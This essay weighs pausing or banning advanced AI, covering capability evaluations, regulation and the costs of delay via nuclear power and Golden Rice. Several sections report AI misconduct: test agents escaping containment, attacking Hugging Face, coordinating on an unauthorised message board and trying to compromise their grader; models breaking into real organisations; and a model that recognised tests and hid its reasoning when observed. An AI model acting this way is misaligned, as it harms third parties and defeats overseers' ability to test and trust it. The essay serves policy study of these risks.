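In a comment on *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (Sharpe, 2025), AI risk researcher Carl Shulman gives the best argument against one country stopping alone. A leading country can slow down at the most dangerous stage because it is ahead of its rivals. If it pauses early and they don't, it loses its lead while AI is still fairly safe, then enters the dangerous stage in a tight race. Shulman supports an international agreement but compares a unilateral pause to NATO destroying its nuclear weapons while Russia and China keep theirs.

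Another commenter, Larks, replies that the rival might feel less hurried and pause too, or might slow down because it had been copying the leader's models and smuggling its chips. Shulman partly accepts the second point but still expects the gap to shrink. His argument is persuasive against a long pause by one country, less so against a short pause that gives rivals time to join, and hardly at all against an agreement that inspectors can check.

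Matthew Barnett, one of the founders of Mechanize, denies in the same discussion that AI companies are trapped in a race. He argues that extinction would kill their owners and employees too, so each company already has reason to choose a safe speed. He thinks they continue because they judge the risks and benefits differently. He is right that better evidence of danger could slow everyone down. But when an executive accepts a 5% risk of dying in return for a fortune, a choice that may be tolerable for him may be terrible for the eight billion people who share the risk and receive much less.

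### How much surveillance would a permanent ban need?

Grace and Shulman both have a few large players in mind, but if training a dangerous model becomes cheap enough, a ban must also restrain small groups and individuals. Nick Bostrom considers the general problem in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), where he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but the urn may contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. For example, physics could have allowed anyone to make a nuclear bomb at home from glass, metal and a battery.

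Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make devastation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, no authority can reliably solve global problems, and people's motives vary so much that somebody will want to cause destruction. Bostrom does not claim to know that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks that if it is, the world might need extremely effective policing and global governance.

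To show what such policing could involve, Bostrom imagines everybody wearing a tag with cameras and microphones. Computers would analyse the recordings and alert officers to suspicious behaviour. He acknowledges that a government could use this system to oppress people and make itself impossible to remove. Someone who fears superintelligence because it might take away human freedom would have to ask whether this surveillance is any better.

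A ban on superintelligence would not need such a system at first, because a few companies and factories control the necessary chips, but the need would grow as training methods improved. One H100 chip can perform about 10²² operations in a year. If training a dangerous model takes 10²⁷ operations today and efficiency triples every year without limit, then after about a decade a single chip could train one in a year. If training can never take fewer than 10²⁴ operations, doing it in a year would require about 80 chips, which is few enough for a small company.

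Governments could control chips instead of people by requiring manufacturers to build in limits, licensing sales and buying back old hardware. This would be far less intrusive than watching everyone, but people already own many millions of graphics processors that can run or train smaller models. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting verification to large-scale computing because broader verification could expose private information and concentrate power. That limit would protect ordinary users only while dangerous training requires large-scale computing.

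### What forecasters expect

Forecasts from 2026 suggest that most specialists do not expect AI to be held back for ever. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reported that its median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. To count as AGI, a system had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. If AGI arrives by 2100, the median expert expected it around 2050, and the median superforecaster, a person with an unusually good record of predictions, around 2047.

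The remaining 20% includes more than the chance that AGI is never built. AGI could arrive after 2100, or exist without most of the panel agreeing that it does. A ban could succeed, a disaster could end the research, or AGI could prove impossible. The forecasters did not say how likely each of these outcomes was. AGI on this definition might also fall short of superintelligence.

The two median answers roughly fit a hazard rate of 2% a year. At that rate, the chance that AGI will not have arrived by 2200 is about 3%. The institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress, so the true rate may be higher. A ban that reduced the rate to 0.2% would have an 86% chance of lasting until 2100, but only about a 14% chance of lasting a thousand years.

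## Studying the limits of AI systems before they are built

If a ban on superintelligence might fail within decades, governments have reason to find out beforehand what such a system could do. Drexler tried to do this for molecular machines by calculation. AI researchers can also calculate what is physically or mathematically impossible, and they can test existing models and extrapolate. Although the calculated limits apply to every possible machine, they rule out very little of what people fear. Tests reveal more about dangerous abilities, but only in existing models.

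### Limits from physics and mathematics

Computing takes energy. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information releases at least this much heat:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, the minimum energy to erase one bit is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. For illustration, we assume that an arithmetic operation erases 1,000 bits, so it needs at least 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules. An H100 chip uses about 240,000 times as much per operation. A training run of 10²⁷ operations on such chips, drawing 400 megawatts for 100 days, uses nearly a billion kilowatt-hours. At Landauer's limit, the same run would need about 800 kilowatt-hours, roughly what an American home uses in a month.

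The human brain runs on about 20 watts. If it performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, as Carlsmith estimated, a machine at the limit could perform about 7,000 times as many on the same power. A computer that avoided erasing information could in principle perform even more. Energy use makes large training runs expensive and visible today, but physics allows computation far above the human level.

Another kind of limit comes from computer science, where some problems appear to be intractable. The shortest round trip through 60 cities is one of nearly 10⁸⁰ possible routes, and most computer scientists believe that no method can solve every such problem quickly. But this limit applies to the hardest cases. In 2006 a team found the shortest route through 85,900 points on a circuit layout, and in practice a route that is 1% too long is usually good enough. Human planners face the same limit, so it does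 not protect them from a machine that plans better than they do.

Encryption is an exception, because its designers choose hard cases on purpose. Even if each guess erased only one bit, trying every 256-bit key would take about three trillion times the energy that the Sun will emit in its lifetime, however intelligent the attacker. But an intruder would look for a flaw in the cipher or steal the key instead, and stealing passwords is an ordinary part of breaking into a network.

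Prediction has limits too. The atmosphere is chaotic, so small errors in measuring it grow exponentially. If errors double every two days, measuring everything 1,000 times more precisely extends a forecast by only about 20 days. The real gain is smaller because errors in small features, such as single clouds, grow faster. A superintelligent forecaster could not predict the day of a storm a year ahead, and it might do little better with elections or wars. But people seldom gain power by forecasting far ahead. A hacking program, for example, can try thousands of computers without predicting which ones are vulnerable.

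One theorem mainly limits what people can find out about AI systems, rather than what the systems can do. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Henry Rice later extended the result to almost any question about what programs compute. So no test can correctly decide, for every program, whether it would ever do something harmful. Engineers can still prove useful facts about particular programs, as they do for some aircraft software, but nobody has managed this for the behaviour of a large language model.

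### How a capability evaluation works

Because theory rules out so little, most advance study of AI consists of measurement. A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do a particular task, often a dangerous one. The examiners choose a task that stands in for the harm they fear. They then try to get the model's best performance by writing clear instructions, supplying suitable software and allowing plenty of time, a step they call elicitation. Finally, they score the result. If the score is above a threshold, the developer or a government is supposed to act, for example by adding safeguards or delaying a release.

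The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a test of this kind on a model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. The British institute had built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Attacking it takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and the institute estimates that a person would need about 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that examiners can group the steps into nine milestones and give credit for partial progress. The model works as an agent, choosing actions and reading their results. It has standard security tools and can use up to 100 million tokens.

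Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A long chain like this can make progress look sudden. If the steps were all equally hard and independent, a model that succeeded at each step 90% of the time would finish the chain only 3% of the time. At 96.3% per step, it would finish 30% of the time, and at 98.4%, 60% of the time.

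The AI Security Institute concluded from the simulation that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company.

A failed test shows much less than a successful one. Mythos Preview could not complete "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office computers on the way, so the institute did not conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. Scores on the company network were also still rising when the 100 million tokens ran out. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, a later version of Mythos Preview was the first model to clear both simulations.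 It finished the company network in 6 of 10 attempts, twice as many as the earlier version. The difference could be chance, since two models that each succeed about 45% of the time would differ by at least this much in roughly a quarter of such comparisons.

Small samples make failure even harder to interpret. A model with a 5% chance of success on each attempt would fail ten attempts in a row 60% of the time, yet an attacker who tried 100 times would almost certainly succeed at least once. After ten failures, examiners can say with 95% confidence only that the chance of success is below 26%.

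Examiners also have to choose how reliably a model must do a task before they count it as able to do it. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reports the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that this 50% standard makes models look far more capable than a 95% standard would. The blogger Zvi, in *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, replies that a model that can do a task at all can probably do it reliably if something checks its results. With a perfect check, five independent attempts at 50% give a 97% chance of at least one success. Zvi's reply applies to hacking, where an intruder can usually tell whether a break-in worked and try again, but Marcus's standard is better for tasks like surgery that allow only one attempt.

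### A laboratory trial with novices

Some dangers depend on what people can do with a model's help. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly let half of them use leading language models, with the developers' safety filters switched off, as well as the internet. The others had only the internet. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

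Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The models seemed to help with parts of the work, such as growing cells, where 68.8% of the people who had them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

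This is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but weak evidence about smaller effects, because so few people finished. By a standard calculation, the researchers would have needed about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who might make better use of the same advice. The models were at least six months old when the results appeared in February 2026. A laboratory trial measures harm more realistically than an exam does, but the model tested may be out of date before anybody can act on the result.

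### How well trends predicted the next models

Scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark show how quickly a measured limit on AI can become outdated. The benchmark consists of small interactive games without instructions, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, no leading model scored above 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software on 3 September. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with different software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory, so testing it only with the standard software would have underestimated its ability.

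Developers can accurately predict some properties of a model before training it. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss, a measure of how badly a model guesses the next piece of text, from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. But a lower loss does not show which skills a model has gained. OpenAI's 2023 technical report describes a reasoning test on which larger models had done worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

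Broad averages have also been fairly predictable. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, and by late 2025 it estimated that the best score was rising by about 15 points a year. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the score rose by about 16 points a year. Hacking ability was much less predictable. The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 broke so sharply from earlier trends on the British institute's tests that it became uncertain whether reliable forecasts were possible.

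Small differences in an estimated growth rate also compound into large differences in the forecast. In METR's data from 2019 to 2025, the length of task that models could complete doubled about every seven months. Its January 2026 figures put the doubling time at 89 days for models since 2024, while later estimates from other groups were around four months. Over two years, task length would grow about 11-fold at the first rate, nearly 300-fold at the second and about 64-fold at the third. A government using these trends could reasonably expect better models next year, but it could not tell which dangerous ability would arrive first, or when.

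### What restrictions gained in 2026

Mythos Preview is the clearest case of a developer holding back a model because of what it could do. Anthropic gave it only to a limited group of defensive partners, who could use it to look for weaknesses in their own software before attackers had anything similar, in a scheme called Project Glasswing (Airbus Protect, 2026). According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead.

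A head start helps only if defenders use it. If the number of computers with a known flaw halves every month once a patch is available, 25% are still exposed after two months, 6% after four and about 1% after six and a half. But somebody has to find the flaw first, and some factories and hospitals never install the patch.

The head start also ends when another developer catches up. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon scored near the top of the same British tests. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. On that estimate, holding back a model protects against foreign rivals for months, perhaps longer if they have less to copy. It may protect against a careless American competitor for only weeks.

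Government action can also cut a head start short. After Anthropic made Fable 5, a weaker version of Mythos, generally available, American officials used export controls to stop foreigners from using either model. According to Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, this forced Anthropic to disable both. Defenders presumably lost access too. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* blames the lack of a comprehensive federal law, which leaves officials to improvise with powers meant for other purposes. The ban did not last, and Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September.

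OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that Astra was extremely good at hacking. The podcast host Rodriguez (2026) praises the decision in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, but reports that the safety testers could not tell whether Astra was safe and that OpenAI released it anyway. The company did limit Astra's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. It later shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported that this version had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. GPT-6.2 Astra was out by 19 November, less than eight weeks after that report (Zvi, *AI #195*).

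Amodei announced further restraint on 30 November, saying that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and would wait 14 days before using a new leading model to help develop more capable ones. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, the forecaster Lifland (2026) estimated the effects with a model of AI progress that he and his colleagues built. The six-week delay would postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because research would continue in the meantime. A 14-day wait after every new model would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Amodei also wanted a law imposing a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland expects would gain about two months.

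These figures are very uncertain, and Lifland thinks the first is slightly too low, but they suggest that the length of a pause is a poor guide to how much time it gains. Tech Trenches adds that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, so the public cannot check whether the company delayed anything.

### Tests that come late or help developers

Examiners can test a model for dangerous abilities only after someone has built it, so capability evaluation is advance study only in the sense that it can come before release. If Mythos was ready in February, it existed for about two months before Anthropic announced it. During such a period, spies can steal the model, or its developer can use it to build a stronger one.

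Developers can reduce the delay by testing a model several times during training and setting the threshold below the dangerous level. The faster abilities grow, the lower the threshold should be. If an ability doubles every four months and examiners test every two months, it can grow by 41% between tests, so the threshold should be about 70% of the dangerous level. Repeated testing helps most with abilities that improve steadily, because a sudden jump like the one on the British hacking tests could still take a model past both the threshold and the dangerous level between tests.

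Tests can also speed up the work they are supposed to make safer, as opponents of geoengineering feared outdoor experiments would. A hard benchmark gives developers a public goal, and an automatic scoring program lets them reward a model in training for each success. ChinaTalk mentions that Chinese companies can save money by training on the same practice environments as American companies do. Examiners can keep their tasks secret to prevent this. But outsiders cannot easily find mistakes in a secret test, and open criticism helped make the bounds on quantum codebreaking trustworthy.

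### Break-ins during tests

In July 2026, OpenAI was running about 1,200 AI agents through ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, outlines what happened. About 95% of the agents ran an unreleased research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents escaped the closed environment meant to contain them, and hundreds attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board and tried to compromise the system grading them. METR investigated and thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked.

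Anthropic had similar failures. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations since April, during tests that people had set up wrongly, Anadolu Agency reported. Outsiders may not hear of every such case. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the Institute for Law & AI cites two other incidents that became public only later, one at the software library RubyGems in May and one at an Australian government health portal in June. The institute warns that a narrow reading of European law could leave similar events unreported.

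The break-ins showed that AI agents could get into some real organisations with real defences, which the British simulation had left uncertain, but the victims had not agreed to take part. Hacking tests are both informative and dangerous because examiners give a capable model tools and a reason to attack. Tests would be safer on machines with no connection to the outside world, much as biologists study dangerous microbes in sealed laboratories, although those laboratories can also fail, as the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk showed.

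Stopping the tests also has a drawback. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had halted external evaluations of hacking ability, which left people knowing less about its models for as long as the halt lasted. The case for continuing is strongest when developers would train and use the models even without the tests. If nobody would build the models without the tests, the full danger of testing would be a reason not to test.

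### Can regulators judge models one at a time?

Many proposals for AI law assume that evaluators can decide which models are safe enough. In an essay of 30 November, Amodei proposed letting the government block a model that presents an unacceptable risk. On the same day, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued that judging models case by case is bound to fail. According to Common Dreams, they reason that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine how dangerous a model will become. They fear that companies would carry on as before "but now with a stamp of approval".

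Evidence from Astra supports their view. Rodriguez reports that Astra could detect around half the time that it was being tested, so its good behaviour in a test might not continue elsewhere. Developers also read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but Astra wrote much less reasoning when testers told it that somebody was reading.

The difficulty is greatest when regulators want strong assurance. *AI companies are unlikely to make high assurance safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, observes that reaching an 80% chance of safety may be much easier than becoming very confident. It discusses reducing the risk of an existential catastrophe to 0.25%. To get there from 20%, regulators would need evidence that a safe model would be about 100 times as likely to produce as a dangerous one. If a dangerous model recognises half of its tests and behaves well only in those, passing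 one test lowers a 20% risk only to 11%. Passing seven would lower it to about 0.2% if the tests were independent, but they would not be if the same clue let the model recognise all seven.

The best reply is that tests can prove a model dangerous even when they cannot prove it safe. In *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, Ojha summarises Amodei's June argument that some risks are now specific enough to test, and that a government can regulate what it can test, as it does with aircraft. When a model completes a simulated attack on a company, regulators can require safeguards without a theory of intelligence. Lifland, who also works at the AI Futures Project, accepts that regulators will have to make disputed judgements. He still wants the government to have the power to block models, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh their own profits against the public's safety.

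This reply justifies giving regulators the power to stop a model, but not relying on them to catch every dangerous one. Much depends on who bears the burden of proof. Under a draft bill from Anthropic, the US Commerce Department would use an independent evaluator's assessment to support its request that a federal court block a model with dangerous abilities and inadequate safeguards. Anthropic's head of federal affairs explains this aim in a statement that Zvi reproduces in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. If the evaluator cannot tell whether a model is dangerous, the department has little evidence to take to court, and the company can proceed.

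If the developer had to prove safety instead, the same uncertainty would have forced OpenAI to wait, because Astra's testers could not tell whether the model was safe. That rule addresses Westover and Sheffield's worry about false approval, but with current testing it could block nearly every new leading model, including many harmless ones. In practice, it would be a moratorium until evaluators get better.

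Lifland and his colleagues would rather cap the computing power that companies can use for AI research. Like a cap on training compute, this avoids judging each model. But whoever sets the cap and decides when to change it still needs some idea of what the models can do.

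## What is lost by not building: nuclear power, Golden Rice and AI

A rule that blocks AI models until somebody proves them safe also blocks whatever good those models would do. In 2000, Max More made a similar complaint about Bill Joy's proposals but did not quantify the loss. Researchers have tried to estimate the lives at stake in two older cases, nuclear power and the genetically modified Golden Rice. Their totals depend heavily on what they assume people would have used instead.

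### Nuclear power

Engineers have built nuclear power stations since the 1950s, so restraint in this case meant building fewer of them. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, which draws on Jeffrey Heninger's case study, estimates that some countries lose tens of billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year because of this restraint. Italy banned nuclear power, while in the United States, by this account, safety oversight made plants ten times as expensive to build.

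Part of that increase came from lost practice. At first, each doubling of total nuclear capacity cut the cost per kilowatt by a constant fraction, much as later happened with solar and wind power. From about 1970, regulation and public opposition reduced the number of new plants and discouraged small design experiments, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build cheaply and safely. High costs then kept orders low. Power companies also could not charge for much of the benefit of new plants, which would have gone to other people as cleaner air.

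Regulation was only one cause of the higher costs. In a 2020 study of five decades of American data, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found that the cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, partly because of safety rules and partly because construction workers had become much less productive.

Kharecha and Hansen, in *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power*, estimated the benefit of the plants that did operate. They took the electricity that nuclear plants produced from 1971 to 2009 and asked how many people would have died if fossil fuels, mostly coal, had produced it:

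deaths avoided = electricity produced × (deaths per unit from fossil fuels − deaths per unit from nuclear power)

They estimated an average of about 29 deaths per terawatt-hour for coal, nearly all from air pollution, and about 3 for gas. From this they calculated that nuclear power had prevented 1.84 million deaths and greenhouse gas emissions equivalent to 64 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. They attributed 4,900 deaths to nuclear power itself, according to Discover's *Nuclear Power Has Saved Millions of Lives, Report Says* (2013). The death rates for fossil fuels are the largest source of uncertainty. The upper estimate was more than 7.5 million deaths avoided, according to World Nuclear News' *Life-saving case for nuclear*, an industry report.

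It matters just as much which fuel nuclear power replaces. A one-gigawatt reactor running 90% of the time produces about 7.9 terawatt-hours a year. On these figures, it avoids about 225 deaths a year if it replaces coal, about 22 if it replaces gas, and almost none if it replaces wind. Popular Science's *Over Time, Nuclear Power Would Kill Fewer People Than Petroleum* reports that the projection to the middle of this century ranged from 420,000 to 7 million deaths avoided, depending on the fuel replaced. Benjamin Sovacool and colleagues objected in 2013 that Kharecha and Hansen should also have compared nuclear power with renewable energy and greater efficiency. The criticism is fair for the projection but less so for the historical estimate, because solar panels could not have powered a 1970s grid.

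The estimate of 1.84 million deaths prevented measures what people gained by using nuclear power, not what they lost by restricting it. The loss can be seen more directly in Germany, which closed nuclear plants after the Fukushima accident in 2011. In a 2019 working paper, Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha modelled how German power stations would have run without the closures. They found that coal, gas and imports had filled most of the gap, and that the extra air pollution was killing about 1,100 people a year. Neither estimate covers the risk that civilian nuclear programmes help more countries to build bombs, which was one of the reasons for restraint.

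### Golden Rice

Ordinary rice grains contain no beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. In 1999 researchers produced a prototype with added genes that made beta-carotene in the grain. The beta-carotene turned the grain yellow, which gave Golden Rice its name. A lack of vitamin A blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and more than half of them die within a year of losing their sight. The developers planned to give the technology away and expected the first commercial varieties by 2002, but ten years later no country had approved Golden Rice.

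Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, estimated how much health India lost because of that decade of delay. They measured the loss in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), each a year of healthy life lost to early death, illness or a disability such as blindness. An earlier study by Alexander Stein and colleagues had found that India lost about 2.3 million DALYs a year to vitamin A deficiency. In that study's pessimistic scenario, Golden Rice would prevent about 204,000 of these a year, or 9%. Over ten years, the delay therefore led to the loss of 2.04 million DALYs, or 1.42 million after discounting later years at 3%.

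Wesseler and Zilberman then worked out how much harm the Indian government must have feared for the delay to make sense. If V is the net benefit of the rice, waiting is reasonable only if the feared, irreversible cost is at least

V × (μ + (1 − q)h) / (μ + h)

Here μ is the discount rate, h is the yearly chance that the doubts will be settled, and q is the chance that the fears will prove unfounded. They value a DALY at a modest $500, which puts V at $2.76 billion, compared with about $20 million to introduce the rice. If μ is 3%, h is 10% and q is 50%, the government must have feared a cost of at least $1.7 billion, or $199 million a year over the decade. They call this figure an indicator of the opposition's economic power.

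Their calculation assumes that regulators and activists caused the whole delay, but problems with the rice itself may have caused part of it. Some early lines contained only 1.6 micrograms of beta-carotene per gram, and breeders did not have much richer ones until 2005. In 2016 Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover found little support for the claim that activists had held the rice back, and pointed to breeders' difficulty in matching the yields of existing varieties. A year later Indian breeders reported that one version had stunted the growth of Swarna, a popular local variety. If the rice could not have been ready before 2010, the loss up to 2012 falls from 2.04 million DALYs to about 400,000. The $199 million would then partly reflect slow plant breeding, because the formula attributes any delay to fear.

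Other assumptions make the estimate too low. It leaves out stunted growth in children and values a year of healthy life at only $500. In *Golden Rice* (2016), the economists Wesseler and Zilberman answered their critics and kept their main conclusion, that misguided regulation had caused the loss of millions of healthy life years.

Opponents argued that a two-year-old would have to eat about 3 kilograms of the rice a day to get enough vitamin A. Wesseler and Zilberman cite a feeding study in which 60 grams, about half a cup, supplied 60% of the vitamin A that China recommends for children aged six to eight. The journal retracted that study in 2015 because the researchers could not show they had obtained proper consent. The Philippines approved Golden Rice for farming in 2021, but a court revoked the permit in 2024. Some children very probably went blind or died because of the delay, although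 the total harm could be several times smaller than the published estimate.

### What people expect from AI

The benefits claimed for AI are far larger. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects superintelligence to cure all diseases and restore old people to youthful health. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has written of a century of scientific progress in a decade. ITIF's Daniel Castro named more modest benefits when he attacked the Sanders and Casar bill: faster medical research and lower costs for families.

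Recent evidence supports Castro's kind of claim better than Bostrom's. In June 2025 Zuojun Xu and colleagues published a trial of rentosertib, a drug for a fatal lung-scarring disease. AI had helped choose both the protein the drug acts on and the molecule itself. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out about 98 millilitres more air than before, while those on a placebo had lost about 20. But the trial had only 71 patients, and most drugs at this stage never reach the market.

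A Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women tested AI in breast cancer screening. Results published in January 2026 show that 1.55 women per 1,000 developed cancer between screenings when AI helped to read the scans, compared with 1.76 when two radiologists read them. This showed that screening with AI was no worse, but not that it was better. AI also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

Both systems do one kind of job, but general models have produced useful results too. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to write and improve programs, found a way to multiply two four-by-four grids of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method. These benefits are real, but nobody has shown that AI can slow human ageing. The largest estimates of what would be lost through delay depend on the hope that it can.

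### How much risk must a year's delay remove?

About 60 million people die each year, out of some 8.2 billion. Suppose that AI would end all deaths as soon as somebody launched it. Each year of delay then costs 60 million lives. If the delay also lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by Δp, it saves 8.2 billion × Δp lives on average. For people now alive, the delay is worthwhile if

Δp > 60 million / 8.2 billion, or about 0.73 percentage points

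Even on an assumption this favourable to speed, the necessary reduction in risk is small. Other assumptions mostly make it smaller.

| Assumption | Cut in extinction risk that justifies a year's delay (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| AI ends all deaths at once | 0.73 |
| The same, but AI launched today would have a 50% chance of killing everyone | 0.37 |
| AI prevents half of all deaths | 0.37 |
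| AI prevents a tenth of all deaths | 0.07 |
| AI gives each person it saves 10 more years, and extinction costs everyone 40 | 0.18 |

The second row is lower than the first because half the people who die during the delay would have died in the catastrophe anyway. In the last row, most of the people AI saves are old and gain only a few years, while extinction also kills the young.

A delay is harder to justify if it might backfire. If a year's pause has a 70% chance of lowering the risk by one percentage point and a 30% chance of raising it by one point, the average reduction is only 0.4 points. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong. It could come too early and discredit later pauses, push the work into military programmes or less careful countries, or let chips and methods keep improving so that AI advances explosively once the pause ends.

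### Bostrom on when to launch

Bostrom asks how long people now alive should want to wait if safety research keeps reducing the risk. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise kill the patient. In his model, people die at a constant yearly rate m₀ until the launch and at a lower rate m₁ after a successful one. The risk of catastrophe starts at p₀ and shrinks by a constant proportion each year, which he writes as a continuous rate r. The best waiting time is

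t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If the number in square brackets is 1 or less, the model favours launching at once. Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40, because the average person has about 40 years left, and m₁ at 1/1,400, roughly the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries. The formula then gives these waiting times:

| Risk if launched today | Risk shrinks by 1% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year |
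|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | 7 months |
| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

Very slow safety progress favours an early launch because waiting achieves little, and very fast progress does so because the work is soon finished.

The waits are short largely because of the value of m₀. A constant rate of 1/40 means that 2.5% of people die each year, more than three times the actual figure of 0.73%. People do have about 40 years left on average, but most of their deaths come late in that period. With the actual death rate, the same formula gives a wait of nearly 12 years instead of eight months when the risk starts at 20% and shrinks by a tenth each year. Allowing for the rise in the death rate as people now alive get older shortens the wait to about ten years. People alive today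 therefore have reason to accept a much longer delay than Bostrom's model implies.

He also considers cases in which safety research speeds up once developers have a finished system to study. For these he advises "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach the capability quickly and then pause before full deployment, typically for months or a few years. He adds that a fixed date is worse than a policy of launching if tests go well and waiting if they don't. That policy requires more reliable tests than the ones GPT-6 Astra went through.

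### Why giving AI up for ever is a different choice

After a delay, people can still launch AI later at a lower risk. A permanent ban takes away that option, so the comparison is between launching AI and living the rest of one's life without it. With Bostrom's figures, launching at once with a chance x of killing everyone raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below 97%. If AI added only 20 years to the 40 people have left, the limit would be 33%, and if it added five, about 11%.

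The same person can therefore support a long delay and oppose a permanent ban. Someone who puts the risk at 20% and expects it to shrink by a tenth each year should want to wait about ten years. But if that person also expects 1,400 years of life after success, even an immediate launch is much better for them than never launching. Supporters of a permanent ban have to reject the expected benefits, believe the risk is close to 100% and will stay there, or care about something other than the life expectancy of people alive today.

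A ban meant to be permanent may also fail. If it had a constant 1% chance of failing each year, it would last a century on average. Nearly everyone alive today would be dead by then, so for them it would be little different from a permanent ban, though later generations would experience it as a delay.

A pause can also turn into a ban. Bostrom imagines that the people who decide are always too young and healthy to be in a hurry, so each generation finds its own reasons to wait. He thinks this danger is greatest under a tightly enforced global agreement, because no one could continue the work. He finds a pause by the leading developer more attractive, since it ends when a competitor catches up. But he notes that any lead is now only a few months, which may be too short for the safety work.

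### "Astronomical Waste"

Bostrom's best-known argument about delay reaches almost the opposite conclusion, because it counts everyone who might ever live. In his 2003 essay "Astronomical Waste", he estimated that if humanity could settle the galaxies around ours, each second of delay would prevent about 100 trillion possible people from living. He used this estimate to argue for safety rather than haste.

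The stars will last for billions of years, so a delay wastes only a tiny fraction of what they could support, while extinction wastes all of it. If their resources last for one billion years, a delay of ten million years loses about 1% of them, and would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by one percentage point. A delay of one year would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by one part in a billion.

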